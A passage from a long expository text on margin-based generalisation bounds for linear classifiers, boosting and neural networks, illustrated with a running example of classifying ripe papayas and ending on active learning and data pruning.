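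Now run the perceptron on all n + 1 papayas. It updates on at most (R/γ)² of them. A papaya that never caused an update has no effect on the weights, so leaving it out gives the same final classifier, which labels it correctly. The test can fail only on papayas that did cause an update, and so

expected risk ≤ (average of (R/γ)² over samples of n + 1) / (n + 1).

If γ/R is at least 0.1 on every sample, the expected risk is at most 100/(n + 1). With about 10,000 examples, this bound is 1%, even if the data has a million features.

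Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, argue that many proofs of this sort rest on a fact that holds for any data, and that one can add the probability at the end. Here the count of failed tests holds for any n + 1 papayas with the required margin, including ones a seller has sorted. Only the step from the left-out papaya to a fresh one needs random draws.

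Online-to-batch conversion gives a similar result from a single pass through the data. Before the perceptron sees example t, its weights depend only on earlier examples, so example t is a fair test of those weights. The expected sum of the successive classifiers' risks therefore equals the expected number of mistakes, which is at most 100. If we choose one of 10,000 classifiers at random, its expected risk is at most 1%. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire used a majority vote of the classifiers instead. As *Online Classification Using a Voted RDA Method* (2013) explains, this doubles the bound to 2%, because the vote can be wrong when only half of the classifiers are.

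An expected risk of 1% is weaker than a PAC guarantee. It would still allow one sample in twenty to produce a classifier with a risk of 20%. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that the perceptron's final classifier also has a small risk with high probability. The relevant property is that the classifier depends on only k of the examples, and that deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. They quote a theorem for such learners: if the classifier makes no training errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk is at most

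2(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (n − 2k).

For the perceptron with γ/R = 0.1, k is at most 100. With ε = δ = 0.01, this gives 28,847 examples.

### Margin or number of features

Hyperplanes through the origin with a million features have a VC dimension of a million. By Hanneke's lower bound, a learner needs at least about 3.1 million examples to guarantee a risk of 1% on every separable task. The margin assumption lowers the requirement to 28,847 examples because it excludes most of those tasks.

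With few features, the VC dimension gives the better bound. For example, Kontorovich and Larsen (2026) prove in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* that with two features, with probability 1 − δ, every line through the origin that separates the n training examples has a risk of at most ln(2/δ)/n. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the risk is at most 0.53%, however small the margin.

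This simple result fails once lines may have an offset or there are more than two features. Kontorovich and Larsen construct tasks on which some separating hyperplane has a risk of order p ln(n/p)/n. But *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) shows that the maximum-margin hyperplane avoids the logarithm and reaches the best possible rate in terms of p, because p + 1 of the examples are enough to determine it.

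Hanneke and Kontorovich's 2020 paper combines the two measures in a lower bound. On separable data, no learner can guarantee an expected risk below a constant times

min(p, (R/γ)²) / n.

A margin of 0.1 therefore helps when there are many more than 100 features, and adds little when there are ten.

### Bounds for every linear classifier

The perceptron arguments apply to one learner, but users often find a hyperplane in other ways and let some examples fall inside the margin. A second group of theorems covers every linear classifier at once. For a given classifier, let L_γ be the fraction of training examples with a geometric margin of γ or less, which is the value at γ of the margin distribution from the previous section. From here on, R = 1; for other data, replace γ with γ/R.

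The starting point was the *fat-shattering dimension*, a version of the VC dimension that takes the margin into account. A set of points is shattered with margin γ if, for every labelling, some hyperplane separates the classes with a margin of at least γ. The fat-shattering dimension of the class is the size of the largest such set. The general definition also allows a separate reference level for each point. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that the bound on this dimension does not depend on the number of features.

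The perceptron gives a quick proof for hyperplanes through the origin. If N points are shattered with margin γ, we can show them to the perceptron one by one and always give the label it did not predict. It then makes N mistakes, so its mistake bound implies that N is at most 1/γ². At γ = 0.1, at most 100 points can be shattered, even with a million features.

Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor used this dimension in 1999 to prove the first margin bounds. If no training example is inside the margin, the risk is at most a constant times ln²n/(γ²n), plus a small term that depends on δ. Otherwise, the risk is at most L_γ plus a constant times the square root of a similar expression.

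In 2002 Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson removed the factor ln²n from the square-root version. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in a class can match labels decided by coin tosses. When L_γ is zero, their bound still shrinks only like 1/√n. David McAllester connected the two cases in 2003, but his bound has an extra term of about √(ln n/n) that remains even when L_γ is zero.

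Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, removed that extra term and reduced ln²n to ln n. Finally, Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

risk ≤ L_γ + c [ √(L_γ (ln(e/L_γ)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

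When no training example is inside the margin, the first two terms vanish and the bound becomes

c [ ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

The next table sets every constant to 1 and γ to 0.1, and omits the terms for δ. In the last column, 5% of the training examples are inside the margin, and each figure is the amount by which the bound exceeds 5%.

| Year of the bound | None inside, n = 1,000 | None inside, n = 100,000 | 5% inside, n = 100,000 |
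| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 2002 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 2020 | 0.69 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| 2025 | 0.33 | 0.0079 | 0.022 |

When no example is inside the margin, the 2020 bound is lower than the 2002 bound at 100,000 examples but higher at 1,000. When 5% of the examples are inside the margin, the 2020 bound is higher even at 100,000. Up to constants, Larsen and Schalburg's bound is at least as good as both in every case.

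With δ = 0.01, the expression is 0.336 at n = 1,000 and 0.0080 at n = 100,000, before multiplication by an unspecified constant c. If c is 3, the bound exceeds 1 at 1,000 examples, so it guarantees nothing, but it limits the risk to 2.4% at 100,000. If c is 130, the bound exceeds 1 at both sizes. Whatever the value of c, a hundred times more data with the same margin makes the bound 42 times smaller.

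Some bounds do have explicit constants. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives a version of the 2002 bound for the hard-margin problem, with a main term of 2/(γ√n). At γ = 0.1, reducing this term to 1% takes 4 million examples, more than Hanneke's lower limit for a million features.

The logarithm in the 2025 bound is necessary. Grønlund and colleagues constructed tasks on which, with constant probability, some classifier has every training example outside the margin but still has a risk of order ln(γ²n)/(γ²n). A bound that holds for every large-margin classifier must therefore be at least of this order.

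### Why the number of features drops out

Grønlund and colleagues, like Larsen and Schalburg, prove their bounds by replacing the infinite class of hyperplanes with a finite one, so that the union bound applies. The margin allows this because a small change to a hyperplane does not change the labels it gives to points far from it.

The first step is to multiply every input x and the weights w by the same random table of numbers, with k rows and p columns, which compresses p features into k. A 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss implies that this compression seldom changes a score w·x by much. The probability that the score changes by more than γ/4 is at most e^(−γ²k/c′), for some constant c′.

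Second, they round the compressed weights at random to nearby points of a grid with a spacing of about 1/√k. This also rarely moves a score by more than γ/4, so the two steps together move most scores by less than γ/2. A training example with a margin above γ usually keeps a margin above γ/2, and a fresh example that w misclassifies usually stays below γ/2.

Third, they count the grid points of moderate length. There are only about e^(ck) of them, for some constant c, so the union bound gives an error term of order k/n. To keep the distortions rare, k must be about ln(γ²n)/γ². For γ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, that is about 690 compressed features, up to a constant, whether the original data had a thousand features or a million.

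The 2020 proof adds the error that rounding causes on the training set to the error it causes on the task. Larsen and Schalburg noticed that these two errors largely cancel, because the same rounding distorts the training set and the task in nearly the same way. This lets them choose a smaller k when some examples are inside the margin.

### A margin assumed and a margin observed

The phrase "the margin is 0.1" can mean two things. It can be a claim about the task, that a single hyperplane keeps every papaya that could ever turn up, not only those in the sample, at least 0.1 away on the correct side. Someone who knows this can work out the figure of 28,847 examples before buying any papayas. The phrase can also describe only the papayas already cut open.

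Larsen and Schalburg's theorem holds for all values of γ at once, so the shopper may insert the margin she observes. But she can't assume that the same margin will hold for a larger sample, because extra examples can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If she finds a margin of 0.1 on 1,000 papayas and concludes that 100,000 will bring the bound to 0.008 times c, she is assuming that the margin will not shrink.

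The evenly spread softness values of the previous section show that the margin bound can get worse with more data. Their margin is about 1/n, and R is 0.5 if we measure from the threshold, so (R/γ)²/n is about n/4. This bound rises from 25 at 100 papayas to 2,500 at 10,000, while the true risk falls a hundredfold. The task has no margin, so the guarantee of success comes from the VC dimension of 1.

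For the maximum-margin classifier itself, the newest result uses only observed quantities. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, consider hyperplanes through the origin. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample is separable, the risk is at most

(648/n) ((R/γ)² + ln(1/δ)),

where both R and γ come from the sample. The bound has no ln n, which doesn't contradict the lower bound of Grønlund and colleagues, because it covers one particular classifier and not every classifier with the same margin.

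The proof extends the leave-one-out argument, which bounds only the average risk. Hanneke and Kontorovich leave out q papayas at a time and count the sets of q that the classifier trained on the rest could get entirely wrong. If (R/γ)² is at most K for each of these classifiers, there are at most e^(8K+2q) such sets. That is a small share of all sets of q when n is large, so a classifier with a high risk must be rare. A separate step covers fresh papayas that lie beyond the observed R. After 1,000 examples, the chance that these make up more than 0.5% of all papayas is below 1%.

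The constant 648 makes the theorem weak at ordinary sample sizes. For γ/R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 68% at 100,000 examples and reaches 1% only at about 6.8 million. The perceptron has a guarantee that can need far fewer examples. Hanneke and Kontorovich's 2020 paper gives a version of the theorem for learners that depend on only k examples, where k is also observed from the data. If the shopper's perceptron ends without training errors after updating on 100 different papayas, 30,695 examples are enough for a risk of at most 1% with probability 99%, and she doesn't need to know the margin.

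These margin bounds all require the learner to fix the features before looking at the labels. Otherwise, the learner could add a feature that equals the label for every papaya in the sample and zero for all others. This would make the observed margin as large as the learner liked without making the classifier any better at judging new papayas.

### Separable tasks that no one can learn

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to data with a positive margin too. Suppose there are 2n kinds of papaya and 2n features, where feature i is 1 for kind i and 0 for every other kind. The resulting 2n points are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular.

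Every labelling of these points is linearly separable. One separating hyperplane has weight +1/√(2n) on feature i if kind i is ripe and −1/√(2n) if it is unripe. The weight vector has length 1, and every point lies 1/√(2n) from the hyperplane, on the correct side. No hyperplane through the origin has a larger margin, because the squares of the 2n weights in a vector of length 1 add up to 1 and so cannot all exceed 1/(2n).

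So all the tasks in the no-free-lunch proof can be linearly separable, and on the worst of them any learner has an expected risk of at least 1/4 after n examples. The perceptron and the maximum-margin classifier both give a score of zero to every kind of input they have not seen. The perceptron can make a mistake on each of the 2n kinds, which is exactly (R/γ)² mistakes, so its mistake bound cannot be improved.

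The margin bounds are consistent with this because they are empty here. With γ = 1/√(2n),

1/(γ²n) = 2,

and a risk is never more than 1. Larsen and Schalburg's theorem doesn't even cover the case, since it requires γ to be at least 1/√n. The observed margin is no more useful. With 2,000 kinds and 1,000 examples, the sample typically contains about 787 kinds and has a margin of 0.036. Larsen and Schalburg's expression is then 0.98 before multiplication by c, while a learner that tosses a coin for unseen kinds has an expected risk of 0.30.

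Separability alone therefore guarantees nothing about the risk with this many features. With a required margin of 0.1, at most 100 points can be separated under every possible labelling. The no-free-lunch proof uses 2n such points, so its tasks violate the margin assumption once n exceeds 50.

On 100 orthonormal points every labelling has a margin of 0.1, so by Hanneke's lower bound no learner can guarantee a risk of 1% with probability 99% from fewer than 309 examples. Grønlund and colleagues prove more generally that for every learner there is a task with a large margin on which the learner's risk is at least of order (R/γ)²/n. Up to constants, then, a margin guarantees the rate in the perceptron's bound, but no faster rate.

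The perceptron also shows how few labellings of a large data set have a large margin. If a labelling of 10,000 points has a margin of at least 0.1, the perceptron finds a perfect classifier after updating on at most 100 of the points. Those points and their labels are enough to reconstruct the classifier, and hence all 10,000 labels. There are fewer than 10²⁷⁴ ways to choose and label up to 100 points, so fewer than 10²⁷⁴ of the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings have such a margin. If coin tosses decided the labels, the chance of a margin of at least 0.1 would be less than 1 in 10²⁷³⁶.

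## Does the margin predict how well a classifier will do?

A margin bound gives only an upper limit on the risk, so a classifier with a small margin may still predict well. The theorems therefore don't establish whether the classifier with the larger margin usually predicts better. Researchers have tested this mostly on voting methods and neural networks. Any such test needs a baseline, because data with many features can have a margin even when the labels are random.

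### Margins that arise by chance

Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of n papayas, each with p measurements. In 1965, Thomas Cover derived a formula for how often a hyperplane through the origin can separate the two classes. It holds when the points are in general position, meaning that no p of them lie on one hyperplane through the origin.

Let C(n, p) be the number of labellings that such hyperplanes can produce, and add one more papaya. Every old labelling still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels exactly when some hyperplane that produces it passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

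C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1).

The separable share of the 2ⁿ labellings therefore equals the probability of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2p, that is the probability that heads are in the minority among 2p − 1 tosses, which is one half. For example, with two measurements and four papayas, 8 of the 16 labellings are separable.

| Papayas, each with 1,000 features | Separable share of all labellings |
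| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | all |
| 1,800 | all but about 1 in 800,000 |
| 2,000 | exactly half |
| 2,200 | about 1 in 100,000 |

The first row has a simple proof, which *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) uses. If the n inputs are linearly independent, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution w for any labels, and that w separates the classes. A shopper who measures 1,000 chemicals in 200 papayas can therefore perfectly separate the ripe ones from the unripe ones, or the ones she bought on a Monday from the rest.

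With that many features, only the size of the margin can be informative, and what counts as large depends on the number of points, n. Points with very many unrelated features are nearly perpendicular, like the orthonormal points of the previous section, so n of them have a normalised margin of about 1/√n under every labelling. Coin-toss labels therefore give a margin of about 0.1 for 100 such papayas, but by the perceptron argument of the previous section, they practically never give a margin that large for 10,000 papayas.

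Even a strong pattern may raise the margin only slightly above what shuffled labels give. Suppose each of 1,000 papayas has one informative measurement, which is 7 for ripe fruit and −7 for unripe fruit, and 100,000 irrelevant ones, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The largest margin is about 12.2, and shuffling the labels lowers it only to about 10. But the maximum-margin classifier for the true labels mislabels fewer than one new papaya in a million, while the one for the shuffled labels is wrong half the time. For the true labels, the leave-one-out bound of the previous section guarantees only that the risk is at most about 70%.

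### Boosting and the voting margin

The longest dispute about margins concerns AdaBoost, a voting method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. It trains simple base classifiers, often small decision trees, one after another, each time putting more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The final prediction is a weighted vote.

The voting margin of an example is the total weight of the trees that label it correctly minus the weight of those that label it incorrectly, with the weights adding to 1. If trees with 80% of the weight label a ripe papaya correctly, its margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The vote is a linear classifier whose features are the trees' answers, but the voting margin is normalized by the sum of the weights, and the geometric margin by the length of the weight vector.

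In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost on a data set of letters. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the combined classifier made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, its test error was 3.1%, although it had more than two million tree nodes. Bounds based on the classifier's size had predicted overfitting.

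Their explanation was that the margins kept growing after the training error reached zero. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every voting classifier satisfies

risk ≤ L_θ + c √( ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ),

where L_θ is the fraction of training examples with a voting margin of θ or less, |H| is the number of possible base classifiers and c is a constant. The number of rounds does not appear. Schapire and colleagues admitted that the bound was too loose for practical predictions. The experiment itself shows only that margins and test accuracy rose together, which could happen if extra rounds improved both for some other reason.

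### Breiman's counterexample

If large margins make a vote accurate, an algorithm that increases the smallest margin should be more accurate than AdaBoost. Breiman built such an algorithm, arc-gv, in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999). It differs from AdaBoost only in the weight it gives each tree.

AdaBoost bases that weight on the tree's edge, the weighted share of examples it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. A tree that gets 80% right has an edge of 0.6 and a weight of ½ ln(1.6/0.4) = 0.69. Arc-gv puts the smallest margin so far into the same formula in place of the edge, and subtracts the result from AdaBoost's weight. If that margin is 0.4, it subtracts ½ ln(1.4/0.6) = 0.42, which leaves a weight of 0.27. Arc-gv therefore gives a tree weight only to the extent that its edge exceeds the smallest margin.

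Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but had a higher test error on almost every data set. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete". He had also proved a sharper bound than the one above, in terms of the smallest margin, which seemed to give even more reason to expect arc-gv to do better.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison with 500 rounds of boosting and 16-leaf trees. Each cell below gives AdaBoost's figure first and arc-gv's second.

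| Data set | Test error, % | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| DNA splicing | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

They confirmed Breiman's result but attributed it to the trees. Arc-gv's trees had the same number of leaves as AdaBoost's but were deeper, and deeper trees come from a larger class, so |H| is larger in the bound. Arc-gv's individual trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five data sets. The explanation is weakest for the digits 1 and 7, where the depths are almost equal but arc-gv's error is nearly twice AdaBoost's.

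Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single split and so all have the same complexity. AdaBoost's average margins were now much larger, between 0.20 and 0.36 against 0.05 to 0.14 for arc-gv. Arc-gv had achieved a good minimum margin by reducing the margins of other examples. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets, though sometimes only slightly, as with 6.28% against 6.38% on the digits 4 and 9.

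So the defence of the theory relies on the complexity of the trees in one experiment and on the margin distribution in the other. The decisive test would need base classifiers of fixed complexity with which arc-gv has larger margins overall. Reyzin and Schapire looked for such classifiers and found none.

Other experiments also suggest that the smallest margin is a poor predictor of performance. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) notes that Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans had already seen AdaBoost often beat an algorithm that produced a larger smallest margin but smaller margins overall. But the paper also reports that test error fell sharply when its own method aimed for a larger preset margin.

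Gao and Zhou (*On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, 2010) answered Breiman's theoretical argument by proving a bound that uses the same quantities as Schapire and colleagues' but is sharper than Breiman's. Since it depends on the fraction of examples below each margin θ, a single outlier can't make it much worse. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, 2019) constructed tasks on which the risk nearly reaches that bound. Larsen and Schalburg (*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, 2025) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for almost all sample sizes.

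A tight bound describes the worst task, however, and says little about which of two classifiers is better on an ordinary one.

### Better predictions with smaller margins

In practice, gradient boosters such as LightGBM have largely overtaken AdaBoost. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, compared LightGBM with AdaBoost using trees of the same size and 200 rounds of boosting.

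| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, LightGBM | Mean margin, AdaBoost | Mean margin, LightGBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Cover | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.170 | 0.028 |
| Boone | 5.9% | 5.5% | 0.311 | 0.082 |
| Higgs | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.075 | 0.018 |
| Diabetes | 26.8% | 26.0% | 0.148 | 0.142 |

LightGBM had a smaller mean margin than AdaBoost but a lower test error on all four data sets. On Forest Cover, AdaBoost had larger margins across practically the whole distribution, so looking beyond the smallest margin does not explain LightGBM's lower error. Tree depth does not explain it either, since LightGBM's trees were deeper on the three large data sets.

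This is because most of LightGBM's trees hardly vote on most examples. On Forest Cover, only about one prediction in 5,000 was close to full strength. Suppose 200 trees have equal weights, and the first votes 1 for a ripe papaya while the rest vote 0. The papaya's margin is 1 after the first tree and 1/200 after the last, although no tree voted against it.

Grønlund and colleagues proved a refined bound, which a small margin increases by less when the individual trees' votes are close to the combined vote. The bound ranks LightGBM ahead of AdaBoost, as the test errors do, while the margin alone ranked them in the opposite order. The researchers designed the bound after seeing the old ones fail, and they describe the match as suggestive, not as final proof.

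### Gradient descent finds a maximum margin

Neural networks have a more direct link to margins through their training. The logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, is about e^(−m) for an example with a large functional margin m. Once a linear classifier separates the data, lengthening its weight vector always lowers this loss, so training never reaches a minimum.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that under gradient descent the length of the weight vector grows without limit, while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin hyperplane. An example with a functional margin of 10 affects the weights about 22,000 times as strongly as one with a margin of 20, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. In the long run, only the examples closest to the hyperplane, called the support vectors, affect the direction.

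According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), the gap between the classifier's margin and the best possible margin shrinks slowly, like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

Other optimisers can maximise different margins. The same paper explains that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, converges to the ordinary maximum margin if a small stabilising constant in its formula stays fixed. Without that constant, it maximises a margin that divides by the largest single weight instead of the length of w. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) describes a third kind of margin for Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices.

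These margins can favour different classifiers. Suppose a ripe papaya is at (3, 1), an unripe one is at (−3, −1), and the classifiers are lines through the origin. The ordinary maximum-margin line is 3x₁ + x₂ = 0. If no weight may exceed 1, the margin is largest at w = (1, 1), which gives the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. A papaya at (−1, 2) is unripe by the first rule and ripe by the second. Each rule maximises the margin by its own measure, and which has the lower risk depends on the task.

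A larger margin can be a disadvantage when labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* proves that, on some high-dimensional tasks, a classifier trained with early stopping needs far fewer examples than any classifier that fits every training label, including the maximum-margin classifier.

### Margins in neural networks

A network with several outputs gives each class a score, and the margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. This number means little by itself, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing a prediction. In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky therefore divided the margins by a measure of the network's weights. Its main part is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it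 can stretch any input. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives their bound in simplified form as

risk ≤ L_γ + (product of the spectral norms) / (γ√n),

up to logarithmic and constant factors.

They trained a network on images with the true labels and again with random ones. It fitted both, so the training error was low in each case, but the normalised margins were smaller for the random labels. The bound was of little use as a guarantee, however. If ten layers each stretch inputs by a factor of up to 3, the product of the factors is 59,049, and with 50,000 examples the bound's second term is below 1 only for margins above 264.

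In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues used margins to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, without proving a guarantee. They measured margins at several layers of several hundred networks, summarised each distribution by a few statistics, and predicted the gap from these. The predictions were good, and better than those from the spectral measure.

A second 2019 study by Jiang and others was less encouraging. It compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks trained with systematically varied settings. A measure built on the product of spectral norms, much like Bartlett and colleagues', had a strong negative correlation with generalisation. Telling networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels is evidently easier than ranking networks that were all trained on true labels.

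In the same year, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter noted that the weight norms in several bounds grow with the size of the training set, so the bounds can get worse with more data while the test error falls. They also objected in principle to uniform convergence, a kind of argument showing that training error is close to risk for every classifier a learner might return.

Suppose the learner in the example of 1,000 papayas with 100,000 irrelevant measurements sets w to the average of yx over the sample. A fresh papaya then gets a score y(w·x) of about 49, give or take 10, so the risk is practically zero. Reversing the sign of every irrelevant measurement in the training set gives a sample exactly as probable as the original. But the same classifier gives each papaya in the new sample a score of about 49 − 100 = −51, so it mislabels all of them. Any guarantee that covers both samples and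 all classifiers learned from such samples must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between training error and risk.

This rules out guarantees that limit the gap in both directions. A margin bound limits the risk only from above, so the example does not refute it, but the bound gives almost no information here for the reason given earlier. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reviews later results on both sides and concludes that it remains unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

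### What recent tests find

The newest evidence is also mixed. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing. They tracked its path norm, both alone and divided by the margin. The path norm measures the size of the weights by combining them along every route through the network. They then changed the optimiser or the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

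The measures changed even though test error barely did. With one optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, it was about a million times smaller and rose and fell irregularly. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth returned the path norm to the size it had with the first optimiser, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude. The same cut reversed the effect of wrong training labels on both measures.

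Defenders of such measures can reply that different optimisers select different classifiers, so a measure should reflect the difference. Zhang and Louis accept this for changes that affect the test error, and object only when the measure changes a lot while the test error stays the same. In their main experiments, most of that change comes from the norm in the ratio, so the results are stronger evidence against the norm than against the margin.

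*Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (2026) tested a much smaller kind of model, the quantum neural network, in which a quantum circuit replaces the layers. Across 19,440 of these networks on two-class image tasks, the inverse of the margin predicted the generalisation gap better than any other measure compared, including the number of parameters and theoretical formulas that combine it with the margin. One test checked that the link held among networks with the same settings.

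How well the margin predicts performance can also depend on the layer where it is measured. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) studied networks that detect images assembled from parts of others, and measured how much their performance dropped on images processed in unfamiliar ways. Margins at the first and last layers examined tracked this drop, but margins at the layers in between did not.

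Most of these network studies predict the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself. A network with a training error of 40% and a test error of 41% has a tiny gap but is a poor classifier.

### When a larger margin is evidence of lower risk

Most results that support the margin as a predictor come from comparing classifiers from one family, trained on the same features and the same number of examples. In these comparisons, larger margins across most of the training set are some evidence of lower risk if the training errors are similar and the margins exceed those obtained with shuffled labels.

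Margins are not comparable across families of classifiers, because a voting margin, a distance to a hyperplane and a normalised network score are in different units. LightGBM shows that even two voting methods may not have comparable margins.

Rescaling the features is no fairer. For the four papayas in an earlier section, a change of unit raised (R/γ)² from 2 to 101 but did not move the best line, so the risk stayed the same. If the shopper knows which of the 100,001 measurements is informative and multiplies it by ten, the margin rises from 12.2 to about 71 and the learner makes even fewer errors, but the improvement comes from her knowledge of which measurement matters.

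Removing outliers raises the margin whether or not they were errors. In the earlier example, softness values are evenly spread and fruit is ripe above 0.5. A sample of 1,000 papayas gives a margin of about 0.001 and an expected risk of about 0.0005. If the shopper discards everything between 0.4 and 0.6 as doubtful, the margin rises to about 0.1 and the expected risk is unchanged. If she discards the papayas between 0.5 and 0.7 instead, the margin is again about 0.1, but the cut-off moves to about 0.6 and the risk rises to about 0.1. She needs a random sample of papayas from which she has discarded nothing to tell the two results apart.

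## Using the margin to choose training examples

In the last section, the shopper raised the margin of her data set by discarding papayas near the boundary, which did not necessarily help her. Selection methods use the margin of each example to decide which ones to label, keep or discard. An example's margin depends on the classifier, so these methods first need a model to score the examples, and their success depends largely on how good that model is.

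### Choosing which papayas to label

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to label. Suppose softness is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and papayas above some unknown threshold are ripe. Squeezing a papaya is easy, but learning its label means cutting it open. As noted earlier, n random labels typically leave a gap of about 1/n between the threshold and the nearest labeled papaya on either side, so locating the threshold to within 1% of the fruit takes on the order of 100 random labels.

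The shopper can instead line up 100 uncut papayas in order of softness and cut the middle one. If it is ripe, the threshold lies below it; if not, the threshold lies above it. Each cut leaves about half of the possible positions for the threshold. There are 101 positions to begin with, so seven cuts are enough, because 2⁷ = 128. She then knows the labels of the other 93 papayas without cutting them. For a risk of at most 1% with probability 99%, the strip argument in the section on sample complexity needed 530 random labels. Binary search over 530 uncut papayas needs only 10 labels to find a threshold that fits all of them, so the same guarantee holds.

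She always cuts the papaya closest to her current best guess at the threshold, which is the one with the smallest margin. Its two possible labels are equally likely, so learning the label halves the range where the threshold could be. A randomly chosen papaya rarely does that. Once the range is 0.02 wide, only one random papaya in 50 falls inside it, and she could have predicted the labels of the other 49.

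Binary search relies on clean labels. If one label in ten is wrong, all seven answers are right only 48% of the time, and an early error can put the threshold far off. Suppose the true threshold is 0.2 and the first papaya, with a softness of 0.5, is ripe but has the label "unripe". The search moves to the upper half, where every papaya is ripe, and the shopper ends up with a threshold of about 0.5, which mislabels 30% of the fruit. With plenty of papayas, she can cut open five of nearly the same softness at each step and take a majority vote. That raises the chance of seven right steps to 94%, but takes 35 labels instead of 7. The search moves toward the threshold, and votes help much less if ripeness there is a matter of chance. If 51% of the papayas at some softness are ripe, she needs on the order of 10,000 labels to tell that more than half are.

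The search also relies on the right hypothesis class. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 but papayas between 0.1 and 0.2 are ripe too. The search starts at 0.5, moves up and never goes below 0.5 again, so all seven labels are consistent with a threshold of 0.6 and the shopper cannot tell from them that her risk is 10%. A hundred random labels would have included about ten ripe papayas from the lower band.

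Even with clean labels and the right class, the saving can disappear when there are two measurements. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for ERMs*, note that linear classifiers with two or more measurements are PAC learnable but not actively learnable in the worst case. For example, suppose the measurements of 100 equally common kinds of papaya lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one kind from the rest, so if every kind the shopper has cut is unripe, any remaining kind could still be the only ripe one. She has to cut practically all of them to be sure.

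Hanneke and colleagues also ask what a selector could achieve if it had all the labels. On separable data with p measurements, the p + 1 examples that determine the maximum-margin hyperplane are enough to label every example correctly. With only p examples, the maximum-margin learner mislabels almost half of some separable data sets, however well the examples are chosen. So with two measurements, three papayas out of a million can be enough, but training on two may be little better than guessing. Finding those three generally requires knowing the other labels.

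### Pruning in a world with a teacher

Data pruning starts from a labelled data set and discards part of it, usually to save training time. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, calculated how much this can help in an artificial task. A perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, labels n random inputs, each with p independent normal measurements. The procedure is then:

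1. Train another perceptron, the probe, briefly on all n examples.
2. Compute the margin y(w·x) of each example with the probe's weights.
3. Keep the fraction f of the examples with the smallest margins, the "hard" ones.
4. Train a new perceptron, the student, to completion on the examples that remain.

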